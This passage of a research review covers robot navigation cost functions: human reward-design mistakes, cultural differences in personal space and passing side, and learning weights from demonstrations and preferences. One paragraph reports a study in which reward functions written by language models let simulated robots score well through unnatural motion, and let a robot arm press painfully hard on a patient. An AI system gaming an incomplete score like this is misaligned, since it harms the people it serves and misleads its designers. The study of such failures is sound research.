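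In the 2023 study *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to solve a small problem. A simulated agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

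More than half of the participants (53%) submitted numbers that rewarded the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This is a plausible ranking of the four states, but the agent could earn the most by standing at the water and drinking forever, collecting 0.3 points at every step and never eating. Most participants (83%) reasoned like this, rating how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up.

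Their mistakes also resemble the one in the corridor. 83% of the reward functions worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when the food and water were in opposite corners. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and ended with one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had passed over another that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm. A path planner does not learn, so this last result applies only loosely to path planning, but Lu's two thresholds show that costs can also work with one planner and fail with another.

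*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. Setting off and crashing halfway to the destination is clearly worse than staying parked, yet seven of the nine functions that could be evaluated gave the crash the higher total. None of the nine required safer driving than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing game, where real-world safety does not apply. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted weights or features by trial and error.

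Knox and colleagues say a designer can start with a small crash penalty and raise it as the car improves, as long as the final function has the right penalty. This is their reply to designers who might defend the low penalties by arguing that a car punished heavily for every crash while it is still learning to drive learns only to stay parked. They add that their checks apply equally to cost functions.

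*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports the study closest to a designer's task of setting weights in a costmap. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) supplied all the features and asked 11 practitioners, each with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set only the eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Participants could watch pairs of recorded landings and see which of each pair a single expert preferred, so there was no dispute about what counted as a good landing. Five participants worked with the total reward for each landing, and programs trained on their weights touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts on average. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, which with five people probably means that one set of weights worked and the other four failed.

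The other six participants also saw a score for how well their weights reproduced the expert's preferences, and their average was 63%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Participants who saw the score still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who didn't.

People can, however, often foresee what a reward function will do if the task is small enough to think through. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested people without expertise in AI on three simple tasks, one of which had a robot carrying a suitcase. Participants' reward functions produced the intended behaviour in 47% of cases in the main study and 67% in two variants. When they stated the goal instead, they succeeded in only 18% of cases in the main study, and in 73% and 67% in the variants.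 Given a finished reward function, participants picked the video of the resulting behaviour from three options 91% of the time. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary because they used only simple tasks in which the outcome of every action was certain. It is much harder to foresee what a planner will do when it weighs thousands of paths through a crowded lobby.

### Better formulas and automatic tuning

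Lu's analysis also lets a designer calculate the settings from the distance she wants, instead of finding them by trial and error. For a passing distance of 1.2 metres on open floor, or 24 cells, she can choose a width of 12 cells. The distance is then twice the width, so the formula gives a P/A of 0.34, and with P at 50 the height has to be 147. The same settings also work in the corridor, where the path along the wall now has the lowest cost by about 300.

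This works for one person standing still. Lu warned that additional people complicate the analysis and that other cost shapes have their own thresholds. For example, the sum of two Gaussians allowed a wider range of passing distances at small widths but also produced jumps. He advised designers to test a new cost by plotting the passing distance for many combinations of settings, so that they find any jumps before the robot is used around people. He also complained that researchers too often publish the settings that worked and leave out those that fail badly.

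Recent work has only partly followed this advice. *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025) describes a planner that stretches a Gaussian in each pedestrian's walking direction. Its designers chose the widths, 1 metre and 0.7 metres, "empirically". *Navigating the Crowd* (2026) refers readers to a public code repository for the weights in its cost function. Other researchers can copy those weights, but they can't learn from the list alone how far they can change a weight before the robot misbehaves. *RESONATE* (2026), which compares eight planner configurations, two of them with Gaussian costs around people, reports a separate tuning phase for each planner. Separate tuning makes the comparison fairer and fits Lu's finding that the right numbers depend on the planner.

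A computer can do this tuning by trying thousands of combinations in lobbies and corridors. It would find the jump that a person adjusting one number at a time is likely to miss, but it can only correct mistakes in the situations it tries. The grid search in *G2-Nav* used a single recording, and a search on a recording from an open lobby could not detect that the wide Gaussian fails in the corridor. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a safeguard for such cases. The robot treats the designer's function as evidence of what she wanted in the situations she had in mind, and plans cautiously in unfamiliar ones. In the corridor, it would take the doubled width as evidence that she wanted more room, rather than as the exact cost of every cell.

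Some software changes the costs while the robot is driving. *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026) presents a system that recognises whether a pedestrian is paying attention and adapts the costmap to match. This is sensible because someone looking at a phone is less likely to step aside. But if the software responds by widening a Gaussian, it could cause the same failure that the designer caused in the corridor, and nobody would be there to check the new path.

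Language models can now write and revise whole reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several systems that do this by training a simulated robot on each version and using the results to improve the next. According to the paper, these rewards typically far outperform those written by people. Most are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

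The paper also shows that unnatural or harmful behavior can score well when the score that guides the search is incomplete. In tests with a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained programs reached at least 75% of the reference score for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A simple script that made the robot hop along facing backwards scored about as well. In another task, a robot arm scratched a patient's itch and did well on the reference score, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

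Only two people rated the recordings, and both had co-written the paper. They largely agreed on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83), but agreed less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Judging politeness is probably more like judging naturalness, so a program that tunes a lobby robot may have to use scores that even two raters disagree on.

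## How norms differ between cultures, and what that does to a cost function

The path in Lu's model jumped because of the shape of a Gaussian and the cost of a detour, so it would have jumped in any country. Okal and Arras raised a different problem, arguing that acceptable behaviour depends on the society and culture of the people around the robot. If culture makes these costs hard to write, norms must differ a good deal from place to place, and in ways that are awkward to express in a cost function. Psychologists have used questionnaires to measure how far norms differ, and roboticists have more recently filmed pedestrians from above in several countries.

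### Hall's zones

Many robot designers take their distances from the proxemic zones Edward Hall published in 1966. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) describes the zones by what people can sense of each other. At intimate distance, within 46 centimetres, vision blurs and people notice each other's warmth and smell. At personal distance, from 46 to 122 centimetres, friends can talk and see each other clearly. At social distance, the next zone out, people have more formal dealings and can only see and hear each other. At public distance, they raise their voices and make little eye contact.

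Accounts of the theory differ on where social distance ends. Sorokowska and colleagues put the limit at 2.1 metres, while *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19* (Gokmen, Turen and colleagues, 2020) puts it at 12 feet, about 3.7 metres. SoGuDiff uses the larger figure for its most distant setting. If a designer used the smaller one instead, the robot would leave much less room for people from the same culture.

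In Hall's theory, cultural norms matter most, and a distance that is intimate in one culture may be personal or social in another. He counted Southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries as contact cultures, where people stand closer and touch more, and North America, Northern Europe and Asia as noncontact cultures.

The evidence for this division was thin. Sorokowska and colleagues note that it was often anecdotal, and that many early studies compared foreign and native students in the United States. These studies found that people from Mediterranean societies preferred to stand closer to others than northern Europeans and North Americans did. Some later studies supported this finding and others did not, the results for Asia were mixed, and nobody had studied African countries.

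### Preferred distances in 42 countries

In 2013, Sorokowska and colleagues questioned 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. They tried to recruit ordinary residents instead of students, and used a drawing to minimise the influence of language. The drawing showed two human figures at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres. Participants imagined that they were the figure on the left and marked how close the other could come during a conversation without making them uncomfortable. They answered for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person.

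The averages differed significantly between countries, but only partly as Hall would have predicted. The Independent's *How personal space boundaries vary in different countries* called Argentina the most "touchy-feely" nation in the survey, which fits his scheme. But Hall had counted the Arab countries as contact cultures, and Lifehacker Australia listed Saudi Arabia among the countries that most value their personal space, along with Romania, Hungary, Turkey and Uganda.

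Sorokowska and colleagues also tested which characteristics of people and countries go with larger distances. The table converts the significant effects in their models into centimetres:

| Comparison | Stranger | Acquaintance | Close person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman instead of man | +3.7 cm | +2.7 cm | not significant |
| 50 years older | not significant | +4 cm | +4 cm |
| Country 20 °C warmer | −16 cm | not significant | +25 cm |

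National wealth and development, favouritism towards one's own group, population growth and the burden of parasites had no significant effect.

A hotel robot is presumably a stranger to most guests. Age made no significant difference to the distance people preferred to keep from strangers, and the difference between women and men is smaller than one cell of a costmap with 5-centimetre cells. *SAP-CoPE* may therefore lose little by giving everyone the same personal space, although the effect of gender was stronger in some countries, including Switzerland, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. A difference of twenty degrees in average temperature corresponds to a difference of about three cells in preferred distance.

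In countries with warmer climates, people let strangers come closer but preferred more distance from those they were emotionally close to. A designer therefore can't adapt a cost function to a country by scaling every zone by the same factor.

The differences within a country are at least as important. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports the survey's results for Croatia, where 614 participants wanted an average of 109 centimetres from strangers, with a standard deviation of 29. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of Croatians want less than 80 centimetres or more than 138. If two countries both had this spread and their averages differed by 16 centimetres, a random person from the country with the smaller average would want more room than a random person from the other about a third of the time. Temperature explains only part of the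 variation between countries, so some pairs of countries differ by more than 16 centimetres.

Anyone who wants a single worldwide figure should be careful with the article's averages of 135 centimetres for strangers, 92 for acquaintances and 32 for close people. After rounding, they are identical to the constants in the regression models, which are the predictions when all the other variables are zero. Unless the researchers shifted the variables so that zero meant average, that case is a newborn in a country with an average temperature of 0 °C and a development index of zero. The constant for strangers also has a standard error of 27 centimetres, which is far too large for an average over almost 9,000 people. In a country with an average temperature of 15 °C and a development index of 0.75, the temperature and development terms alone would lower the prediction by 38 centimetres. The real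 average for strangers is therefore probably well below 135 centimetres.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out another limitation: participants only judged what they thought they would prefer, and nobody observed what they did. The task was also about a conversation with another person, and the same people might answer differently about a robot that drives past them.

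### Everyday manners in 90 societies

Norms about distance could be unusual, so it helps to look at other manners too. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in ten situations, giving 150 combinations such as singing on a bus or laughing out loud in a library. Each participant rated a random selection of these on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

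Societies ranked the combinations similarly, and Eriksson and colleagues call the variation between them relatively small. Mälardalen University's announcement of the results, *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), describes the similarities as much greater than the differences.

The differences that did exist were related to how much priority a society gives to protecting individuals over loyalty, authority and purity. Scores for this priority ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Each additional point was associated with a 0.28-point rise in the average rating, so the model predicts a gap of about 0.9 points between these two countries, on a rating scale whose ends are five points apart. The more individualistic societies were more permissive in general, but stricter about behaviour that has bad consequences for others.

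The survey also asked whether people would object to each combination of behaviour and situation because it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Judgements of vulgarity depended almost entirely on the behaviour, and the situation accounted for only 9% of the variation. The situation accounted for 60% of the variation in judgements of inconsiderateness and 79% for lack of sense. Individualistic and less individualistic societies largely agreed on which combinations were inconsiderate (a correlation of 0.92).

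A robot that cuts through a conversation or blocks a doorway is inconsiderate rather than vulgar. If movement follows the same pattern as the behaviours in the survey, its rudeness depends more on the situation than on the movement itself. A fixed cost for each kind of movement would then often be wrong, even among people who share a culture.

Norms also change within a society. Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with a survey from 20 years earlier. People had become more accepting of crying in all 22 societies compared, and of listening to music on headphones in all but one. In most, they had become less accepting of flirting and arguing. A cost function that suits a country today may need revision later.

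At least 55% of the participants were students, and their average age was 27. No question covered where people should walk or how close they should come to each other, so the survey supports only a general expectation that manners are more alike across societies than robot designers may fear.

### Pedestrians in the ACME dataset

The ACME dataset, on which Marpally and colleagues tested an ordinary planner, also provides evidence about how people walk. Eight teams in five countries collected the data by driving robots among pedestrians, and they looked for crowded times and difficult places such as blind corners and narrow corridors. The robots ranged from a four-legged machine 40 centimetres tall to a 1.33-metre service robot. The operator chose a goal before each run. Where possible, operators stayed well away from the robot so that passers-by would think it was driving itself, but three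 teams used suitcase-shaped robots that a person guided by hand.

Seven of the teams also filmed the area from above, for 43.5 hours in total. Software traced the path of each pedestrian, and members of the research team checked and corrected the tracks. This produced about 72,000 tracks. The Spanish site had no overhead camera, so the findings about pedestrians come from seven sites in four countries:

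| Site | Country | Overhead footage | Tracks | Layouts in the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National University of Singapore | Singapore | 10.0 h | 31,848 | Open, wide corridor, narrow corridor |
| Miraikan (science museum) | Japan | 12.4 h | 21,322 | Open, wide corridor, narrow corridor |
| Keio University | Japan | 3.8 h | 5,095 | Open |
| University of Michigan | United States | 5.1 h | 3,728 | Open, wide corridor |
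| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | 2.7 h | 1,987 | Wide corridor, narrow corridor |
| George Mason University | United States | 2.3 h | 3,186 | Wide corridor |
| University of Bonn | Germany | 7.3 h | 4,892 | Open |

Marpally and colleagues looked at pairs of moving pedestrians who came within four metres of each other. For each pair, they recorded the point of closest approach, the distance between the two people at that point, and the direction of one as seen from the other.

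People tended to pass each other on the side they drive on. In Germany and the United States, people overwhelmingly passed on the right. In the open areas and wide corridors of the Singaporean campus and the Japanese museum, they tended to pass on the left. The preference was weaker in the narrow corridors there, and less clear at the crowded Asian sites in general. In dense crowds, people followed one another in lanes, so more of the closest approaches were in front or behind.

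Distances varied less. In open spaces, people kept a similar distance in front of them everywhere, though it was slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. At all three sites with footage of both open areas and corridors (Singapore, Miraikan and Michigan), people left less room at their sides in the corridors, where less space was available.

The result on passing sides is more convincing than the one on distances. Crowding can obscure a preference for one side, but it is unlikely to turn a preference for the right into one for the left. It is hard to separate the effect of culture on distance from the effects of other differences between the sites. The German footage was all filmed outdoors, while Miraikan is a museum where visitors slow down to look at exhibits. Six of the seven sites are university campuses, so many of the pedestrians are probably students. Singapore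 and Germany have one site each, so any peculiarity of the site looks like a national difference. The sites in Singapore and Japan were also more crowded than those in the United States and Germany, and in a crowd the closest approach depends on how much room there is as well as how much people want.

Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing the differences in side clearance to culture, because corridors with the same label may have different widths. The four-metre limit could also make the sites look more alike, since it leaves out every pair that kept further apart. About three-quarters of the tracks come from two places, the Singaporean campus and the museum.

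The comparison covers only distances between pedestrians, so a designer who copies those distances into a robot's cost function assumes that people want to keep the same distance from a robot as from each other.

### Where the differences enter the cost

Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, set out a general form of the planning problem. Leaving out the terms for smoothness and the like, the planner looks for the path that minimises

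λ₁ · goal + λ₂ · obstacles + λ₃ · social(path, ψ)

among all paths that stay at least a distance d from every person. The weights λ₁ to λ₃ cannot be negative. The symbol ψ stands for a description of the social situation, which can include who is interacting with whom and on which side people pass. Cultural differences can affect each of these parts, and some are much easier to accommodate than others.

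When cultures differ in the distance people prefer, the designer can adjust the cost function by changing one number. If guests in one country are content with 1.0 metre where those in another want 1.2, she can lower d. With a Gaussian cost, she can use Lu's formula to find the new width. On open floor, the settings for a passing distance of 1.2 metres included a width of 60 centimetres, and reducing it to 50 makes the robot pass at 1.0 metre, with the height unchanged. This is about the easiest change to make, provided the designer knows which distance people want.

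When two cultures pass on different sides, the cost term for passing side changes sign. A robot that keeps to its right in Singapore will end up on the same side of the corridor as oncoming people, who keep to their left. Raising the weight on the keep-right norm makes this worse, so in the general form the designer has to change ψ. Once she knows that the side differs, she can make a good first guess from the local traffic rules. Whether the robot should adopt the local habit is a separate question.

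Some cultural differences require adding a feature to the cost function. Sorokowska and colleagues cite studies, including one about military rank, in which people kept more distance when they differed in social status. A planner that uses only positions and speeds cannot apply such a norm, whatever its weights. The designer has to add rank as an attribute, and the robot has to recognise it, perhaps from a uniform. Many designers also consider adding age, but the survey of 42 countries gives little reason to do so for strangers.

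Group membership is a harder case, since people in different countries may show it differently. Gokmen and colleagues cite a report that people in crowded queues in the United States keep their personal space, while people in similar queues in China may stand close enough to touch. A robot that identifies groups by how close people stand could mistake a Chinese queue for a group of friends. It would then apply the norm for groups instead of the norm for queues, even if the weights on both were correct. The same report states that Americans admit only spouses and children to their intimate space, while Chinese people admit many more. If so, the same distance between two people suggests different things about their relationship in each country.

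Finally, people may agree on all the norms but disagree on which should give way when they conflict. In the hotel lobby, raising the weight on closeness from 1 to 3 sent the robot back between the two people talking. Suppose these weights are for two countries where people care equally about conversations but differ in how much they mind a robot near them. The robot would interrupt the conversation only in the country with the higher weight, so a designer cannot adapt one norm to a new country and assume that the others will still work.

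Crowding can change these priorities too. Marpally and colleagues report that the people who guided the suitcase robots in Japan said "Excuse me" when they disturbed someone, often after making others change course or cutting between people who were interacting. The operators judged such routes reasonable in a dense crowd. They still recognised the norm about conversations, but gave it less priority where following it was impractical, and apologised. A cost function that scores only the path can't account for the apology. Because the two Japanese sites were also among the most crowded, we can't tell from them whether operators elsewhere would have made the same choice.

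There is evidence that societies differ in their general moral priorities. Eriksson and colleagues based their individualism scores on asking people to choose between two wrongs, such as causing someone pain or being disloyal to their kin, and the answers differed widely between societies. But neither this survey nor ACME tested whether people in different countries would resolve conflicts between navigation norms differently, such as whether a robot should pass close to one guest or split up a family. Cultural differences in resolving these conflicts could make cost functions hard to write, but the size of the effect is unknown.

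### Differences inside one building

Most robots do not travel between countries. A robot that stays in one hospital or hotel still encounters many of the same difficulties.

In *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation*, Banisetty and Feil-Seifer quote a participant in Mutlu and Forlizzi's ethnographic study of a robot in a hospital (2008): "Well, it almost ran me over... I wasn't scared... I was just mad". The robot had clipped this person before, and it had hurt. The complaint makes sense in any culture, because being hit by a robot is unpleasant everywhere. But the participant was angry and not afraid, which shows that people judge more than the physical danger. A single quotation cannot show how opinions varied within the hospital, but people there who had never been hit may well have minded the robot less.

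A robot that walks alongside a nurse has to stay close to her, while one that passes her in a corridor should keep its distance. The robot needs a different cost function in each case, even though the nurse, her culture and her preferred distance from strangers are the same. Banisetty and Feil-Seifer use this example to argue that a planner should recognise what kind of encounter it is in, because a planner written for one kind may fail in another, and most planners handle only one. Their proposed system first classifies the encounter, using features such as distances, and then selects the objectives that matter for it.

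Within one culture, preferred distance also depends on the relationship. In the Croatian sample, people wanted 33 centimetres more from a stranger than from someone close to them, which is twice the effect of a 20-degree difference in temperature on distance from strangers. *Contextual modulation of preferred social distance during the Covid-19 pandemic* reports a much larger gap, between 1.7 metres for someone participants lived with and 4.6 metres for a stranger. Fear of infection presumably inflated these figures, since participants also wanted more distance from a friend who worked in a hospital than from one who had been out cycling. Hotel staff who see a robot every day might come to treat it more like an acquaintance, while each new guest meets it as a stranger.

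Chen, Lee and Rahman (2023), in *Perceived Interpersonal Distances*, compared 100 young Taiwanese with 100 young Southeast Asians living in the same place. The distances participants chose depended significantly on the other person's gender and whether they wore a mask. A robot has no obvious gender, but the result suggests that its appearance may matter as well as its path. Two hotels on the same street could then need different distances if their robots look different.

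Some personal differences cannot be written into a cost function. Haim-Nachum, Sopp and colleagues (2024), in *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances*, found this link across many countries, for distances from both friends and strangers. A hotel robot cannot detect a guest's childhood experiences, and few guests would want it to. The designer can only choose a distance that suits most people, or let the robot respond when someone steps back.

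National culture therefore accounts for only part of the difficulty, and how much depends on the norm. It largely determines which side people pass on, but this difference is also the easiest to look up and put into a cost function. Preferred distances vary between countries, but the spread within Croatia is larger than most of the effects that Sorokowska and colleagues identified, and corridors and crowds change the distances again. Okal and Arras may be right that culture matters a great deal when norms conflict, but the evidence so far concerns general morality, not navigation.

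Their wording also allows for the rest, since they mention social as well as cultural aspects of the people involved. If the hotel opened a branch in Singapore, its designer could change the side on which the robot passes people in an afternoon and adjust the distances after watching some guests. She would still have to decide, as she did at home, whether two people standing together with their phones are having a conversation.

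## Learning the weights from people

A designer who can't decide whether two guests looking at their phones are having a conversation could watch what other people do. If nearly everyone who crosses the lobby goes round such pairs, the robot should probably go round them too. Methods that learn a cost function build on this idea. The designer still chooses the features, but the weights come from people's behaviour or judgements.

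Okal and Arras thought learning the weights from people was a promising way around the difficulty of writing costs by hand. Hotel porters may not know whether avoiding an interruption is worth 7 extra metres or 17, but they steer luggage trolleys politely across the lobby all day. Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, add that the approach models what motivates people's actions instead of the actions themselves. A robot with a cost function can plan a new path if someone moves a sofa into its way, while a robot that only replayed a recorded path would be stuck.

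### From paths back to weights

A planner starts from the weights and finds a path. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which are recorded paths that serve as examples of correct behaviour, and looks for weights that would explain them. People don't always take the best path, so the method has to allow for some variation. In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost:

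P(path) = exp(−cost(path)) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(−cost) over all possible paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. The name refers to entropy, which measures uncertainty in information theory. Of all the distributions whose average features match the demonstrations, this one has the highest entropy, so it reflects as few assumptions as possible beyond what people did.

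To fit the weights, a program compares the average amount of each feature in the model's paths with the average in the demonstrations. *Robot navigation from human demonstration* (2022) gives the rule for a reward function: each weight changes in proportion to the demonstrated average minus the model's average. For a cost function the sign flips, so if the model's paths cross more conversations than people's paths do, the weight on crossed conversations goes up.

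Suppose ten porters each drive the robot across the lobby from the earlier example. Nine steer it around the two talkers and one steers it between them. With the original weights of 1, 1 and 5, the path between the talkers has a cost of 19 and the path around them has a cost of 21, so the model gives these paths probabilities of 88% and 12%. The table shows one update, in which each weight changes by a tenth of the difference between the two averages.

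| Feature | Weight before | Average the model expects | Average of the ten porters | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length in metres | 1 | 12.60 | 16.5 | 0.61 |
| Metres driven within 1.2 m of a person | 1 | 2.24 | 3.8 | 0.84 |
| Conversations crossed | 5 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 5.08 |

The path through the pair now has a cost of 14.1 and the path around them has a cost of 13.7, so the probability of the detour rises from 12% to 58%. The program repeats the update until the averages match. By then the weights are about 0.30, 0.72 and 5.14, and the predicted probability of the detour is 90%, matching the nine out of ten porters who took it.

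A planner needs only the ratios between weights, but here their overall size matters too, because it represents how consistent people's choices are. If the program doubled the final weights, the model would predict that 99% of drivers go round.

A real costmap has too many paths to list, so the program has to calculate the expected features cell by cell and repeat this after every update. Okal and Arras thought the main challenge for inverse reinforcement learning was the lack of algorithms that need little computing time and little data.

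The Bayesian version also measures how uncertain the weights are. It starts with a probability for every possible set of weights and raises or lowers each probability according to how well those weights explain the demonstrations. Suppose the designer fixes the first two weights at 1 and considers 5, 10 and 15 equally likely as the weight for crossed conversations. Three porters then drive across the lobby, and all go round the talkers. The probability of 5 falls to 0.1%, while those of 10 and 15 rise to 46% and 54%. Three drives are enough to reject 5, the designer's original weight, but not to choose between 10 and 15. An ordinary fit would return a single weight without showing this uncertainty.

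### Okal and Arras's case study

Okal and Arras tried the method on a robot in a simulated crowd. They chose three features: the distance to people, the distance to the lines that connect people who are interacting, and the robot's heading relative to its goal. They recorded ten demonstration paths driven with a joystick and used an extended Bayesian algorithm to infer the cost function from them. They added these costs to the ROS costmap as an extra layer, and an A* planner replanned the route on that map twice a second.

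The robot with the learned costs then traveled between 25 pairs of start and goal points and was compared with a robot that treated everything as an ordinary obstacle. It passed all the norm tests, and its results on them differed significantly from the other robot's. Its paths were longer and had more changes of direction, but these differences were not statistically significant.

Encouragingly, ten short drives were enough. The finding about path length is weaker, since 25 runs could easily miss a moderate difference, and Okal and Arras say that it neither confirms nor rules out a loss of efficiency. The norm tests, on personal space and interaction areas, also measure nearly the same things as the features, and Okal and Arras had decided what counts as an interaction before anyone drove the robot. The case study therefore shows that a program can find weights for norms that the designers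 have already defined.

They had also decided which features to include. Two years earlier, Vasquez and colleagues had pointed out that researchers typically chose features ad hoc, without systematically checking the alternatives or how they affected the robot's task. They built software to make these checks and used it to compare two inverse reinforcement learning methods and several feature sets in large-scale simulations, using objective and subjective measures of performance.

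A comparison like this lets designers test their choice of features before putting a robot among people. But simulated pedestrians follow programmed rules, so features that suit them may not suit real people. Instead, Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, used a large dataset of real pedestrians in an uncontrolled environment. They also replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can represent more complicated relationships between features and rewards.

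### A network that recognises queues and conversations

Eirale and colleagues' neural network turns a 24-by-24-metre map of the people and the goal into a costmap of the same area. In simulation, it sent the robot to the back of the queue.

Eirale and colleagues trained the network on 500,000 artificial examples. For each one, a program first placed costs on an empty map, such as a U-shaped barrier, and then added people and a goal in positions that fit those costs. This is much easier than inferring the costs from an arbitrary arrangement of people, which is what the network has to learn. The program also added people standing alone, so that the network would not learn to put a barrier around every person.

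The training examples contained queues of two to five people and a single pair in conversation. The tests included longer queues and larger groups, and Eirale and colleagues counted a costmap as successful if it led to a path that respected the queue and the groups:

| Test | People | Scenes | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queues | 2 to 15 in the queue | 400 | 95.75% |
| Groups | 2 to 7 per group, up to 5 groups | 300 | 98.67% |
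| Both | 2 to 9 in the queue, 2 to 4 per group | 300 | 97.33% |

The network therefore generalized beyond its training examples, but its failures still followed from them. It often missed curved queues, because every queue in the training data was straight. It also started to fail when people in a queue stood about three metres apart, and it could mistake a group near the goal for a second queue. When separate groups stood closer together than the people within each group, it sometimes put barriers in the wrong places.

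This is a strong result for recognising situations, but the designers decided what a queue looks like and where the robot may drive. The network learned to apply their decisions and did not learn the norms from people. Because it receives only positions, it can't distinguish two guests talking from two guests using their phones, so it probably treats both pairs alike. Eirale and colleagues suggest that a vision system that detects who is talking to whom could refine the costs.

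*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to learning the norm itself. It presents a neural network that predicts costmaps from a few demonstrations and the layout of the scene. In a photorealistic simulation where a robot and a person met at a narrow crossing, the robot learned to give way and avoid deadlocks without a handwritten rule for yielding. This is useful because yielding is hard to describe with a static cost around a person, but the result comes from one kind of encounter with one simulated person.

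Sato and Law object that black-box learning methods make a robot's behaviour hard to predict or guarantee. This is a good objection to neural networks, but it applies less to a weighted sum, because a designer can read three learned weights as easily as three she wrote herself and can change them if the robot misbehaves.

### Choices and corrections

Demonstrations require someone who can drive the robot well. It is often easier to show people two paths and ask which they prefer. The usual model for such answers is the Bradley-Terry formula, which for costs is:

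P(A preferred to B) = exp(−cost(A)) / (exp(−cost(A)) + exp(−cost(B)))

This is the maximum-entropy model with only two possible paths, so a program can fit the weights in the same way. It can also fit them to rankings. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), a study in which participants designed signals for a small robot, asked users to rank several robot behaviours and treated each ranking as a set of pairwise choices. For example, a ranking of four behaviours gives six pairwise choices.

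The designer can also use active learning, which means choosing informative questions, a few of which can replace many demonstrations. In the Bayesian example, three drives left open whether the weight on crossed conversations should be 10 or 15. Apart from this weight, driving round the talkers added only 7 to the cost of driving between them, so the detour had the lower total cost under both weights. The designer should ask about a lobby where the detour adds 12, because the path between the talkers then has the lower total cost if the weight is 10, and the detour does if it is 15. If the hotel manager prefers the detour, the probability of 15 rises to 90%. If he prefers the path between the talkers, the probability of 10 rises to 94%.

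A correction is a choice that somebody makes while the robot is driving. If a porter sees the robot heading between two guests and steers it round them, the program can record that he preferred his path to the planned one, but not why. In the lobby, his path is longer, runs closer to the queue and avoids the guests' conversation. If the program updates all three weights from this correction, the weight on length changes five times as much as the weight on conversations, because the paths differ by five metres and only one conversation. Asking someone to choose between two paths that differ only in length and in whether they cross a conversation avoids this problem.

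Some recent systems learn from preferences without asking people for them. In *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a program compares pairs of short segments of simulated driving and assigns the preferences. If the robot collided with a pedestrian in only one segment, the other gets a preference of 0.9. Otherwise, the segment in which the robot got further towards its goal gets about 0.7. This value goes up or down by less than 0.1, depending on how often the robot came dangerously close to pedestrians. A neural network then learns a reward function from these labels using the Bradley-Terry formula.

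Chen and colleagues generated the data in a simulator with six pedestrians in a circle with a four-metre radius. In the recorded driving, the robot reached its goal in 76.2% of attempts and collided in 23.6%. They report that robots trained with the learned rewards consistently outperformed other current methods on standard measures. They also tried the system on a real robot.

They automate the answers because human labels are expensive and subjective. This makes sense for collisions, which a program can detect without anyone's opinion, but for social norms the designer needs to learn those subjective judgements. The automated labels also contain priorities that the designers chose. Since the adjustment is always below 0.1, the piece with more progress always gets a preference above 0.6, however often the robot came too close to people. In the Bradley-Terry formula, preferences of 0.9 and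 0.7 correspond to cost differences of 2.2 and 0.85, so choosing these labels is much like choosing weights by hand. None of the three criteria covers queues or conversations.

Artificial answers are more useful for testing a learning method, because the researchers know which weights it should find. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) used a simulated user whose reward function had five known weights:

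| Feature | Weight in the reward |
| --- | --- |
| Smallest distance to a pedestrian | 0.10 |
| How far pedestrians deviate because of the robot | −0.20 |
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Pedestrians are unpredictable, so the researchers simulated each robot action 50 times in each scene. They then compared a learner that assumes people judge an action by its average outcome with one that allows for people distorting probabilities. If a guest treats a 2% chance of a collision as if it were 8%, a learner that assumes she takes the 2% at face value can fit her caution only by setting the weight on collisions four times too high. The robot would then be far too cautious wherever a collision was likely enough for her to judge the risk correctly.

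### A written cost as evidence

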